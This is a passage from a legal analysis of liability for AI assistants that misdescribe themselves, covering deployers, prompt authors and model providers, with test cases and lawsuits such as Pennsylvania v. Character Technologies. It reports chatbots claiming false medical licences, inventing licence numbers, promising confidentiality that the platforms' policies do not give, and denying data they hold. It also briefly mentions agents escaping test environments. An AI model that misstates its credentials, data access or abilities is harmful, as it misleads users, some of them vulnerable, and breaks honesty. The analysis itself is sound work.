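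Careful testing is the best defence to a negligence claim. In the Hangzhou case, the court accepted that the company had taken reasonable care over the false campus information. The company had put conspicuous warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface, and had used several layers of technical safeguards. The user also hadn't suffered actual harm. Air Canada offered the tribunal in its case no such evidence of care. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG advises companies to keep incident logs and dated versions of their warnings so that they can prove their care later.

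The Hangzhou judges were considering a general-purpose chatbot, and they thought it unrealistic to expect a company to check every answer in every field of knowledge. A grocery chain checking its assistant's self-descriptions has far fewer questions to test. It can ask what the assistant sees, what the service stores, who can read the conversation and what the assistant can do, then compare the answers with its own systems. The Hangzhou court also expected more of services in areas such as healthcare and emotional companionship. Liang concludes that Chinese courts will expect more care from companies with more control and more commercial benefit.

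When liability for deception doesn't require fault, testing the assistant doesn't make a misleading answer lawful, though it may persuade a regulator not to sue or a court to be lenient. Fault can still matter later. Under the Hamm ruling, the clinic faces fines of up to €250,000 for each future violation of the court's order, but only if the violation is its fault.

### The verdict on the silent prompt

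In test case A, the prompt gave no guidance on discussing the customer's city, and the model by default denied having it. The denial should count as the chain's statement because the chain offered the assistant as a source of answers about its app, supplied the data that made the denial false, and could probably have corrected it with one sentence in the prompt. Under deception law that does not require fault, the chain is responsible if the denial was also likely to mislead customers and affect what they did.

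A negligence claim would be harder to win. The chain was probably careless if its assistant gives the denial every time, but reasonable testing could easily have missed a rare denial. Either way, most customers would have no financial loss to claim for.

The chain's best argument is that the habit came from the provider. This may justify making the provider pay a share, but the denial is still the chain's statement to its customer. The Hamm clinic had hired an outside firm to build and train its chatbot, and the court still held the clinic responsible.

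The deployer's liability is less certain than the Hamm ruling alone might suggest, because the appeal could overturn it and DLA Piper found no similar decision in the United States. German law also requires a direct connection between the statement and selling or providing a service. The clinic's chatbot ended each false answer by offering an appointment, which made the connection obvious. A grocery assistant that denies knowing a customer's location may not be selling anything at that moment, so a court would have to decide whether answering questions about the app is part of the service.

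## Who answers when someone else wrote the prompt

The Hamm ruling concerned only the clinic's responsibility. It left open what the person who writes a chatbot's instructions might owe to users or to the company. On some platforms that person is a member of the public, and the company's staff may never have read the instructions.

### What an author controls

A contractor who writes a prompt for the grocery chain follows the chain's instructions, and the chain can read the draft, test it and ask for changes. Someone who builds a custom GPT, or publishes a character for strangers to talk to, writes for their own reasons and usually without anyone's approval. Popular platforms for such characters include Character.AI, a role-playing site, and Meta's AI Studio. Users have made more than 18 million characters on Character.AI, so its staff can't check descriptions the way the chain can check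 a single prompt.

The creators of these characters have fairly limited control over them. The Consumer Federation of America's *Complaint and Request for Investigation* (2025) describes the forms they fill in. On Character.AI, creators enter a name, a tagline, a description, a greeting, a voice and some search tags. On AI Studio, they describe what the character does and what makes it unique in up to 1,000 characters, and the platform generates the name and tagline. Its advanced settings let creators write a welcome message, suggest opening questions and guide replies in particular situations.

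Users see the greeting exactly as the creator wrote it. After that, the model writes the replies, and the creator's description only influences them. The platform chooses the model, the on-screen warnings, what to store and which characters appear in search results. It can also refuse certain characters. Users report that Character.AI blocks Superman and Adolf Hitler. The company also removed characters based on school shooters after journalists wrote about those characters.

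### The complaint about therapy bots

The Consumer Federation, an association of US consumer groups, sent its complaint on 10 June 2025 to the FTC and to the attorneys general and mental-health licensing boards of every state. Twenty-one other organisations signed it. They accused Character.AI and Meta of letting "therapy bots" make false claims about their licences, experience and confidentiality.

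The most popular therapist character on Character.AI, with more than 46 million interactions, told the testers that it was a Licensed Clinical Professional Counselor. When they asked for its licence number, it said its code of ethics prevented it from giving one. On AI Studio, a character called "Therapyy" claimed licences in Washington DC, New York, Maryland and 33 other jurisdictions. The "secure link" it offered as proof led to a page that didn't exist.

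Both characters also promised confidentiality. The one on Character.AI made an exception only for legal demands such as subpoenas, while Therapyy claimed the protection of HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Yet both companies' privacy policies allowed them to use conversations for purposes such as product development and marketing. These promises are the same kind of false self-description as the grocery assistant's denial, but people are more likely to discuss depression with these characters than with a grocery assistant.

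The characters also seemed to break the platforms' rules. Meta told users in its terms not to solicit professional advice from its AIs or use them to deceive people. Character.AI banned content that "seeks to provide medical, legal, financial or tax advice". The Consumer Federation of America argues that it is deceptive for a company to publish such rules while hosting and promoting characters that plainly violate them. Blaming the creators would be a weak defense for Character.AI, because after the testers had stopped using the site, it emailed them to promote ten different therapist characters.

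### The character whose description was accurate

The testers also created their own Character.AI character, "Trauma therapist", and specified in its description that it was unlicensed. One of them asked it for its licence numbers and the states that had licensed it, adding that they were "glad to see you are a licensed therapist". The character answered that it was licensed in North Carolina, with the number 5255, and was working on a licence for Florida. The testers found nobody with that number in the North Carolina social-work board's online records.

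This test shows that a character's creator can be blameless, since the description was accurate and the model contradicted it. Anyone who saw only the conversation might have concluded that the creator was posing as a therapist.

A single conversation can't show how often this happens, though, or exactly why. The tester's question implied that the character had a licence, and the model may have followed that premise. The description also called the character "unlicensed" but didn't instruct the model never to claim a licence, and the name "Trauma therapist" suggested that it had one. Such an instruction might have worked better, as a specific honesty instruction did in Diep's experiments. The testers could have learned more by asking "Are you licensed?" twenty times with "unlicensed" in the description and twenty times without it.

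The test does help against a platform that relies on Section 230's protection for other people's content. A commentator quoted by TechTarget expects Character.AI to use this defence against Pennsylvania. But a creator who wrote "unlicensed" can hardly have provided the chatbot's claim to hold a licence.

#### Later tests

*No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, January 2026) reports further tests of five widely used Character.AI characters, four presented as therapists and one as a psychiatrist. One researcher had a single conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each. When the researcher asked, "Are you going to share what I'm telling you?", all five promised not to do so without consent, although the psychiatrist made an exception for a risk of harm. One replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." Character.AI's policies reserve the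 right to "commercialize" what users submit.

That question was much less leading than the one in the 2025 test. Since all five characters gave similar answers, the promise probably comes from the model's general picture of how therapists talk, not from five authors who each decided to lie about privacy. Confirming this would require the characters' full descriptions.

The characters' authors look worse on credentials. Hengesbach and Winters found that only one of the five falsely claimed a licence in conversation, but one character's "About" section called it "a licensed therapist", and another's read "I'm a psychiatrist, trained to diagnose and treat mental health conditions". Someone presumably wrote those lines before any user asked a question.

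Sometimes the user supplies the deciding instruction. In *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, White (2026) reported that characters on five other companion and role-playing sites gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers. The Replika character first said it couldn't give advice, and produced a number only after the reporter told the character it was a doctor. Kindroid, another of the five, said that its model invents a licence number to match the role, just as it would invent a fictional patient history. That probably describes the mechanism accurately, but it is less convincing as an excuse, because White found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed doctors in the same circumstances.

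### Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies

Public authorities have concentrated on the platforms. The Texas attorney general opened an investigation into Meta AI Studio and Character.AI in 2025. Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors* reports that the Character.AI inquiry concerns chatbots that "masquerade as mental health professionals". Opening an investigation doesn't establish that either company broke the law.

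Pennsylvania went further and sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, on 1 May 2026. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

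The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether it could assess whether medication might help, and it answered, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and registration in the UK. When the investigator asked whether it was also licensed in Pennsylvania, it said yes, mentioned a stint in Philadelphia, and gave the licence number PS306189, which is not a valid number for practising medicine in the state.

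Pennsylvania brought its claim under its Medical Practice Act rather than for deception. Under the Act, only a medical doctor may practise medicine, purport to practise it, or "hold forth as authorized" to do so, for example by using a doctor's title. A court can stop a violation without proof that anyone was injured, so the state's case does not depend on financial loss, which most users given a false self-description would be unable to show. The Pennsylvania Department of State asks for an order that the company cease and desist. The Shapiro Administration, the state governor's office, announced that it is also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues.

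#### Who wrote Emilie

The state sued only the company and did not say who had written Emilie. The law firm Dechert calls the character user-created. Athni, in *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals*, notes that the state did not pursue that user, and considers it an open question whether a platform's developer is liable under medical licensing law for what user-created chatbots say. The state may have sued only the company because creators can be hard to identify and an order against one of them would not affect the other psychiatrist characters on the site.

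In one paragraph of the petition, the state accuses the company of practising medicine by "allowing" a character to pose as a licensed doctor. In another, it alleges that the company itself practised medicine "through the use of" its AI system. Under the first theory, a platform would have to police what creators write. Under the second, the creator hardly matters, because the company's own model produced the offending words.

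The licence number fits the second theory better. A user inventing a psychiatrist who trained in London would have had little reason to include a Pennsylvania licence number, so the model most likely made one up when the investigator asked. But the title "Doctor of psychiatry" was in the description before the conversation began. The state argues that presenting oneself as a psychiatrist is unlawful even without a false number. If a court agrees, and the Act covers people who write characters, the user who chose that title might also have broken the law.

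#### The company's defence

A Character.AI spokesperson told Bloomberg Law that the company's user-created characters are "fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying" and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers (*Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*). As Dechert summarises the legal argument, a user who knows an interaction is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it.

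Reliance may matter little under a statute that doesn't require an injured user. The company's better argument is probably that a fictional doctor, like an actor in a hospital drama, doesn't hold itself out as a doctor. It can add that the investigator had created his own character for talking to others on the site, as someone joining a role-play might. But an actor doesn't answer viewers' questions about their own symptoms and then give them a licence number supposedly valid in their home state.

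The wording of the disclaimers helps the company. In the January 2026 tests, a line below the text box read "Treat everything it says as fiction", and therapist characters opened with a notice that they were not licensed professionals. The second notice, which was more specific, disappeared once the conversation started. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026) suggests that the defence may struggle because Emilie's claims were so specific. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told White she wasn't convinced that disclaimers get through to users at all.

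The case was still pending in June 2026, according to Dechert, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

### What makes an author answerable

An author is most clearly to blame when they knowingly write something false about the product. A creator who describes a chatbot as "a licensed therapist" knows that no board has licensed it. Fiction complicates this, because a hobbyist who writes "you remember nothing that people tell you" may be describing a ghost with amnesia. That author should not be blamed if users can see that the line is part of a story. The excuse is weaker for a page that people find by searching for "licensed therapist", because some of them are presumably looking for help.

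A prompt's author can also be to blame without writing a false sentence, by ordering the assistant to hide something. Lin and colleagues found a prompt that did this. Its author could easily have foreseen that someone would ask about data access and that the model would deny having any.

Omissions are the hardest case. Suppose a contractor knows that the grocery app puts the customer's city into the model's input, but writes a prompt that doesn't mention it. If the chain hired the contractor to explain the assistant's data access, leaving out the city was careless at best. If the contractor was hired to write recipe suggestions, the chain should have found someone else to explain the data access. A hobbyist on Character.AI usually can't see what the platform collects, and so has nothing to disclose.

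The law may treat these authors differently even where the moral case is the same. Consumer-protection law mostly concerns business conduct, so a contractor is an easier target than a teenager who publishes a free character for fun. US courts can hold individuals personally liable for a company's deceptive practices if they took part directly or had the authority to control them. That rule could cover an employee who wrote a concealing instruction on a manager's orders, although a regulator would normally care more about the manager and the company.

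### Keeping a prompt secret and ordering a false answer

Companies have ordinary reasons to keep a prompt secret. It may be expensive to write and easy for a competitor to copy, and it may list the tricks the company wants its assistant to resist. None of these reasons requires the assistant to mislead anyone about what data it has. A useful test of an instruction is whether the assistant could follow it and still answer honestly.

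| Instruction | An honest reply that follows it |
|---|---|
| "Do not reveal the text of this prompt." | "I have instructions that I can't share. I can see that you're in Leeds." |
| "Do not discuss the customer's location." | "I can't discuss that here. Your location settings are in the app's menu." |
| "Say that you have no access to the customer's location." | None, if the model has the city |

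The middle instruction causes the disputes. Snap's published line for My AI was a milder version. Someone who writes such a line hasn't ordered a lie, but should know that models told not to discuss something sometimes deny it instead. One more sentence would prevent this: "If the customer asks, say that the app provides their city." Someone who thinks of that sentence but leaves it out because the truth might put customers off is much closer to the third row.

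An assistant can decline to repeat its instructions without misdescribing itself, but it makes a false statement if it says "I have no special instructions" when it has two thousand words of them.

### What evidence would decide

A screenshot of the conversation shows what the assistant said but not why. To apportion blame, an investigator needs the exact text the model received in that conversation, including any data the software filled in and anything the platform or provider added above the author's prompt. The template in the author's files may not contain the line that led to the false statement.

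Version history shows who added a sentence and when. If a line denying access to the customer's location is older than the location feature, the author probably told the truth and someone else later made the line false. If the author added the line a week after the feature, that looks like concealment. Messages between the author and the deployer can show what each of them knew. A draft in which a contractor asks "Should it admit to having the city?" and gets the reply "no" would be about the strongest evidence of this kind.

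The Consumer Federation's test was informative because the testers had written the description themselves and could publish it. In its petition, Pennsylvania quotes only Emilie's short public description. The state could ask the court to order the company to hand over the rest of the description, its edit history, and the logs of other users' conversations with Emilie. Those logs would show whether Emilie claimed a licence routinely or only when an investigator asked.

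Some of this evidence can disappear quickly. A creator can rewrite a character after a complaint, a company can replace a prompt in its next release, and a provider may delete its logs. Deployers that keep dated copies of their prompts protect innocent authors as well as themselves. If the records survive and the same version of the model is still available, an investigator can also rerun the old prompt without the suspicious line.

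### The verdict on the concealing prompt

In test case B, the assistant denies having the customer's location because its instructions tell it to conceal the location or deny having it.

The prompt's author deserves most of the moral blame if they knew the assistant would have the city and wanted customers to believe otherwise. They are more to blame for writing "say you have no access" than for writing "never mention it". An author who did not know the app supplied the city was not hiding anything and may only have been careless.

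The grocery chain still has to answer to its customer, whoever wrote the line. If an employee wrote it, the chain can hardly disown the employee's purpose. If a contractor wrote it, the chain commissioned the prompt and could have read it. The chain may have a good claim against the contractor, and a regulator might pursue the contractor directly for taking part, but the customer shouldn't have to find out which firm wrote the line.

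The hardest case is a character written by a hobbyist. The platform didn't ask for the instruction and, with millions of characters, may not have noticed it. But the platform collects the user's location, decides whether to pass it to the model, and can rank its own text above the creator's. It could add a rule to every character that a user who sincerely asks what data the service has must get an accurate answer or a link to the settings. A platform that lets strangers write instructions about its data handling without adding such a rule should answer for the false denial along with the character's author. If it has the rule and a character occasionally fails to follow it, the platform has a better defence to a negligence claim, though perhaps none to a deception claim that doesn't require fault.

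## When responsibility reaches the model provider

ChatGPT is a first-party assistant, deployed by the model's own provider, OpenAI, so every reason for holding a deployer responsible for its assistant's statements applies to OpenAI. The provider behind the grocery chain's assistant is in a different position because its name may appear nowhere in the app and the customer has never dealt with it.

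### When the provider runs the assistant itself

A court in Hamburg held a provider responsible for its own assistant in only a few sentences. In August 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok told a German user on the social network X that the campaigning association Campact got a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, the court issued a preliminary injunction on 23 September that bars xAI from spreading the claim.

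LG Hamburg (2025) reasoned that the company had made Grok's statements its own by presenting them on an account it ran. The judges saw no reason to think that users discount a statement because an AI wrote it. Users would give Grok's answers particular weight because its output described them as based on facts.

Grok's description of itself counted against xAI, whereas ChatGPT's had helped OpenAI in *Walters* because ChatGPT had admitted that it couldn't open the link. Courts in both countries evidently expect people to take an assistant's statements about its own reliability seriously.

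The Hamburg ruling is weak authority, though. It is an interim decision, and xAI submitted no defence although it had the chance. The false statement was also about Campact, not about Grok's own data or abilities.

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI goes further, because the state treats an assistant's way of talking as a claim by the company. Florida sued five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains only allegations, most of them about suicides, violence and children's use of ChatGPT. But the state also lists ChatGPT's "use of first-person pronouns, emotive language, and other anthropomorphic features" among OpenAI's deceptive representations, alleging that these features falsely suggest human characteristics. Utah's equivalent list in its suit against Snap did not include the chatbot's own words.

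OpenAI could reply that hardly any adult takes "I" as a claim to be human. Florida argues that young users may not understand the difference, and that others may think they are talking to an aware intelligence. A court would need evidence of what users believe, which makes this claim harder to prove than a false denial about location, which a court can check against the text the model received.

Florida's account of Allan Brooks includes a statement closer to an ordinary false self-description. Brooks spent weeks developing a supposed mathematical discovery with ChatGPT. When he asked whether it was role-playing, it answered, "No, I'm not role-playing," but he eventually learned that it had made the discovery up. According to the state, ChatGPT also told him that he needed the paid version to develop the theory further, and he subscribed immediately. If a court accepts this account, the conversation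 led to a purchase, which is very strong evidence of materiality.

Florida's separate fraud claim rests on OpenAI's own marketing, including the statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and doesn't depend on what ChatGPT said. Like Utah, Florida could win based on statements that a company's staff wrote.

### When another company's name is on the assistant

The Hamburg reasoning doesn't easily extend to a provider in the background, because the judges relied on who ran the account. The Munich ruling on AI search summaries is more ambiguous. LG München I held the search company responsible because it had introduced the AI, offered it to users, and alone could influence its algorithms. There, one company did all three. With a wrapped assistant, the grocery chain offers the AI to users while the provider controls most of how it works, so a lawyer could quote the same passage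 against either.

Under US law, a claimant would generally need to show that the provider itself did something wrong, such as supplying a tool for deceiving people, giving the deployer false information, selling a defective component, or leaving a known falsehood uncorrected.

### Supplying the means to deceive

US courts have long held that a company can violate the FTC Act by giving others the means to mislead the public, even if it never speaks to a consumer. This "means and instrumentalities" theory is the most obvious way to hold a model provider responsible, but it suffered a setback in the FTC's main attempt to use it against a generative AI company.

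Rytr's AI writing service could draft customer reviews, among other things. In September 2024, the FTC alleged that the reviews it generated contained specific details unrelated to anything the user had typed, according to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. The FTC argued that the tool's "likely only use" was to help people deceive customers, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 a final order banned it from offering any review-writing service. Two commissioners dissented, including Ferguson, who later became chairman.

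A year later, on 22 December 2025, the FTC set the Rytr order aside by a 2–0 vote, with Rytr's consent. President Trump's AI Action Plan had required it to review past orders and seek to change or drop any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC described three situations in which the doctrine may apply and found that the 2024 complaint fitted none of them.

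| When the doctrine may apply | Why the FTC thought Rytr's case didn't fit | A model provider that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material | Nobody alleged that Rytr had created such material itself, or that any false review had been used | One that gives deployers a ready-made false sentence about data |
| The product is inherently deceptive | The tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for the user to edit | Hardly any, since a general-purpose model has countless honest uses |
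| The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that its customer will use the product to break the FTC Act | Large numbers of reviews didn't show that Rytr knew of illegal use, or even that anyone had published them | One that keeps serving a deployer after learning that its prompt conceals data access |

The FTC also dropped its unfairness claim, because the complaint hadn't shown that the service was likely to injure consumers or that any injury outweighed the benefits.

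Ferguson's main objection, which the FTC repeated, was that the theory against Rytr would equally condemn the makers of pencils, printers and billboards, since someone will use each of these to make a false advertisement. It is a strong argument against holding a provider responsible for everything its customers do, and it protects a provider whose model, without the provider's knowledge, merely follows a deployer's prompt to conceal information.

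The pencil comparison works less well when the falsehood comes from training, because a pencil doesn't add claims that its owner never thought of. In test case A, the grocery chain never asked the assistant to deny having the customer's location, and no employee read the denial before it reached the customer. Rytr's customers could read a review before deciding whether to post it. But the doctrine as the FTC describes it still depends on what the supplier knew about its customer's plans, and a chain that forgot to mention location in its prompt had no plan to deceive anyone.

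The FTC's view of what counts as a "reason to know" seems generous to suppliers. Few honest people need tens of thousands of customer reviews, and Rytr could see from its own records how many its subscribers were generating. Still, the distinction between general and specific knowledge matters. OpenAI trains its models to follow instructions like those given to Fred, the bot told to pretend it doesn't know it runs on GPT-4. The company can foresee that some deployers will use this to mislead customers, but on the FTC's reasoning it would probably be responsible only if it had some reason to suspect a particular deployer, such as a detailed complaint about that deployer's prompt.

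The Rytr reversal does not bind courts, and a future FTC could take a broader view. The FTC also wrote that courts and the agency have recognised "at least" three situations, which leaves room for others. For now, though, a provider faces little risk under this doctrine unless it wrote the false words or had reason to know what its customer was doing.

### False information given to the deployer

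Skadden describes the FTC's current policy as a "dual approach". The agency has become reluctant to penalise companies for what others might do with their AI tools, but it still pursues companies that make false claims about their own products. A provider that makes a false statement to a deployer belongs in the second group.

If a provider tells its business customers that it deletes conversations after 30 days but keeps them for 90, the FTC could challenge that as an ordinary false claim about a product. The buyer doesn't have to be a member of the public. In April 2025, accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over FTC allegations that it had misrepresented whether its AI tools could make a website meet accessibility guidelines. That claim was aimed at people who run websites.

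The false statement can also spread widely. A hundred deployers might copy the 30-day figure into their privacy notices and system prompts, and a hundred assistants would then give users the wrong answer. Each deployer would have made a false statement to its own users, but all the statements would have the same source.

A user would have difficulty suing that source directly. The grocery customer never read the provider's documentation, so couldn't have relied on it. In a negligence claim like the one in *Moffatt*, the customer would also have to persuade a court that the provider owed a duty of care to a stranger. The chain is a more natural claimant, because it read the documentation, wrote its prompt accordingly and may have had to pay for the result. How much it can recover may depend on its contract and on any indemnity, a promise by one company to cover another's losses.

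A deployer can weaken its claim against the provider by oversimplifying the provider's documentation. For example, OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days by default, with exceptions. If a deployer turns that into "We never store your chats", OpenAI has an easy defence. The deployer needs to find a statement in the documentation that was false as written or misleading because it omitted something important.

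### Product liability for the model as a component

Someone injured in a crash caused by defective brakes may be able to sue both the car maker and the supplier of the brakes. Megan Garcia made a similar argument about a language model after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. She sued the company behind the site, its founders and Google, where the founders had worked on an earlier model before starting the company.

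In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, including the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Garcia had alleged that Google took a substantial part in building its models into the app. The judge had to assume this was true, so the ruling didn't establish what Google had done. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, on undisclosed terms, before any jury or appeals court had tested the component claim.

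The ruling would help the grocery customer very little. Google's alleged involvement in Character.AI was much closer than that of a provider selling the same API to thousands of businesses. The judge also treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than the ideas or expressions in it. A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app, while a false sentence looks more like expression. A plaintiff could still describe the defect as the model's failure to check its input before answering.

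A bigger obstacle is the kind of harm. US product liability law generally compensates people for physical injury and damage to other property, but not for merely believing something untrue, which is all that happened to most people who received a false answer about their location. The EU's new product liability rules cover software, but they are also limited to certain kinds of damage. In its product claims against OpenAI, Florida argues that ChatGPT is defective because ordinary consumers wouldn't expect it to encourage self-harm or violence, or to cause addiction and cognitive decline. The state doesn't list being misled about data among those injuries.

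A false self-description can contribute to physical harm, however. Florida repeats an allegation from another lawsuit that ChatGPT told Joshua Enneking it would alert the authorities if he described specific and imminent plans to kill himself, and then did not do so. He died by suicide. A person in danger, or a relative who reads the conversation, might rely on such a promise instead of calling for help. If that happened, the false statement about the service's abilities would have contributed to the injury, and a product liability claim would be much more promising.

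### A recurring falsehood that the provider leaves alone

A provider that has heard about a false answer many times is in a weaker position than one that could not have known. The Munich judges thought it might be reasonable to require a company to check an AI summary only after someone has pointed out that it may be unlawful, but they didn't have to decide that question because the two publishers had already complained.

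The publishers sent their first complaint on 2 February 2026. The company replied that it couldn't process messages sent to the address they had used, so they used its online form. On 10 February, a search still produced a similar summary, and on 24 February the company asked for more information. LG München I pointed out that the company could have checked the summary against the web pages it was based on, without contacting anybody. The court also refused to limit the company's duty to obvious violations.

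Complaints about a wrapped assistant usually go to the deployer first. A customer who notices the contradiction will write to the grocery chain, if anyone, and the chain may never tell the provider. A claim based on the provider's knowledge would be strongest if several deployers had reported the same false denial and included the text the model had received, and the provider had neither corrected the model nor warned its other customers.

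A provider could argue that such a rule would discourage it from looking for faults. If it tests its model and publishes a weakness it finds, it creates evidence against itself, while a competitor that never tests can plead ignorance. States have already used OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report in a similar way. Utah quoted it to show that Snap should have taken more care, and Florida quotes it to show that OpenAI knew its model could give dangerous advice.

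This is a serious concern, but courts can reduce it by considering what a reasonable provider would have found out, as well as what this one knew. A provider then gains no advantage over its competitors by avoiding a simple test. Courts could also give providers credit for warning deployers quickly and specifically. A deployer would know what to check after reading "The model may deny having location data that you put in the prompt", but not after reading "The model can make mistakes".

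### What the provider can fix and what it can't know

Two arguments about providers seem to contradict each other. One is that the provider should be responsible for the consequences of a habit the model learned in training, because only the provider can correct it. The other is that the provider can't know which data reaches each of thousands of products, so holding it responsible for what the model tells their users would be unfair.

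The first argument is slightly overstated, since Snap changed My AI's answers about location within days. But Diep's experiments suggest that a new instruction doesn't always work, and a deployer that never notices the problem won't write one. Its customers will keep getting false answers until the provider corrects the model.

The second argument is correct about the deployer's databases but not about the model's input. In all four test cases, the customer's city is in the text that the provider's servers process. To detect when its model denies having information it was given, the provider can write artificial prompts that each contain a city, ask "Do you know where I am?" a few hundred times, and count the denials. This doesn't require knowing anything about the grocery chain or reading real customers' conversations.

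The provider can't run an equivalent test when the location stays in the chain's database. Nobody could reasonably expect the provider to know what is there. But it can train the model to answer that it can't tell what the app has stored, which is true whatever the database contains.

The two arguments therefore apply to different mistakes. The provider is mainly at fault when its model ignores its input or claims knowledge it doesn't have, and the deployer is when it withholds a fact the model needs for a full answer, such as where the app stores location data. In test case A, both made a mistake, and the provider's may have affected many more people.

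### The FTC's investigation of AI companies

US regulators may soon learn much more about what providers tell people. On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. The investigation began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). A spokesperson declined to say more, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

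Two weeks later, Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that the FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays the details, most of which came from one person familiar with the matter. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC reportedly also plans to make executives testify about their products.

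The marketing and privacy documents could reveal whether providers have made false statements about data handling. But there is no public sign that the FTC is looking for false self-descriptions or is interested in assistants sold under other companies' names. Press reports link the investigation to incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites an ABC News report that the FTC is examining possible unfair or deceptive acts, a description that would cover almost any consumer-protection case. The FTC has not published a full list of the companies involved or said what conduct it suspects. The investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

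### The verdict on the ignored instruction

In test case C, the app gives the assistant the customer's city, and the grocery chain's prompt instructs the assistant to say so. The assistant still denies having the city. Similarly, the Consumer Federation's character claimed to have a licence even though it was described as having none.

The provider deserves most of the blame for the first such denial, because the chain supplied accurate information and a clear instruction, and the model failed to use either. But the provider would probably not be legally liable to the customer. It didn't write the false sentence into any document or know that this deployer's assistant would produce it, and the customer suffered no physical injury. The chain could recover its losses only if the provider had promised more reliability than it delivered. Providers rarely promise that a model will follow every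 instruction, and OpenAI states that its models don't fully follow the *Model Spec*.

The chain is still liable to its customer under deception law that doesn't require fault. The case for this rule, which may seem harsh, is that the customer can't tell whether the model ignored an instruction or was never given one, and that the chain chose to let a model answer questions about its app.

Repeated complaints change the position of both companies. Once the chain has sent the provider a dozen examples with the full prompts, the provider should correct the model or warn its other customers. If it does neither, a regulator would have good reason to pursue it. The chain could stop relying on the model for this question by having its software recognise questions about location and display a fixed, accurate answer, a little like the filter that the Hamm clinic added to its chatbot. If the chain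 does nothing for six months, it can no longer put most of the blame on the provider.

### The verdict on the false documentation

In test case D, the provider's documentation wrongly said that its location feature sent the city only to a search tool. The chain relied on this in good faith and wrote a false line, which the assistant repeats.

The provider should be held responsible for this mistake. It built the feature, it was the only party that could see both the documentation and the hidden message containing the city, and it told its customers something false about where personal data goes. A deception claim doesn't depend on whether someone meant to mislead the chain or forgot to update a page.

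The chain would have had trouble finding the error. If it had asked the assistant "Do you know where I am?", the assistant would have said no, as the chain expected. The chain might have noticed if the assistant had mentioned Leeds in another conversation, but it had no particular reason to look.

A regulator could act against the provider for its false statement to the chain. It could also try the means-and-instrumentalities theory, because the provider supplied the false claim that the chain passed on. That would stretch the doctrine somewhat, since technical documentation isn't marketing material and the chain wrote the final sentence. But the objection that a pencil maker isn't liable for what its customers write has little force here, because the provider supplied the claim as well as the tool.

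The customer can still hold the chain to the false answer, and the chain can then try to recover its losses from the provider. If the provider corrects the documentation and tells deployers, the chain needs to correct its prompt promptly. If it leaves the old sentence in place for months, the false answers that follow are mostly its own fault.

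## What usage policies and contracts settle

In test case D, the grocery chain relies on the provider's documentation, gives customers a false answer and then wants the provider to pay for the consequences. Whether it succeeds depends largely on what the two companies agreed before launch. Their commercial contract covers fees, liability and third-party lawsuits, and it usually makes the provider's usage policy binding. Deployers don't sign documents like OpenAI's *Model Spec*, but they affect whether the model will follow a prompt to mislead customers.

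### What deployers agree not to do

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, prohibit using the company's services for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits a longer list of deceptions, including deceptive products and bots that claim to be human. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, dates the current version to 12 November 2026 in its summary, *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

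| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading users | Bans using its services to manipulate or deceive people | Bans deceptive products, and deceptive techniques that distort behaviour by impairing decisions |
| Saying that the assistant is an AI | No express duty | Required of every consumer-facing chatbot |
| Naming the underlying model | No express duty | Not required |
| Professional credentials | Deployers may not state or imply that the AI has any | Bans misrepresenting credentials |
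| Responsibility | Deployers must follow the policy and the law | Deployers must make sure that the agents they build or offer follow the policy |
| Sanctions | Loss of access or other penalties, with a right to appeal | Warning, slower or limited access, suspension or termination |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a rule specifically about assistants that misdescribe what data they have. A deployer that ordered such a statement would be breaking a general ban on deception, which leaves room for argument. "Deceit" normally implies an intention to mislead, so the chain in case D, which believed the documentation, probably hasn't broken OpenAI's rule. It could still be liable to customers under deception law. Anthropic also forbids deployers from using its products to break any applicable law. If a court found that the assistant's answer violated consumer law, the chain would probably also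 have broken its agreement with Anthropic.

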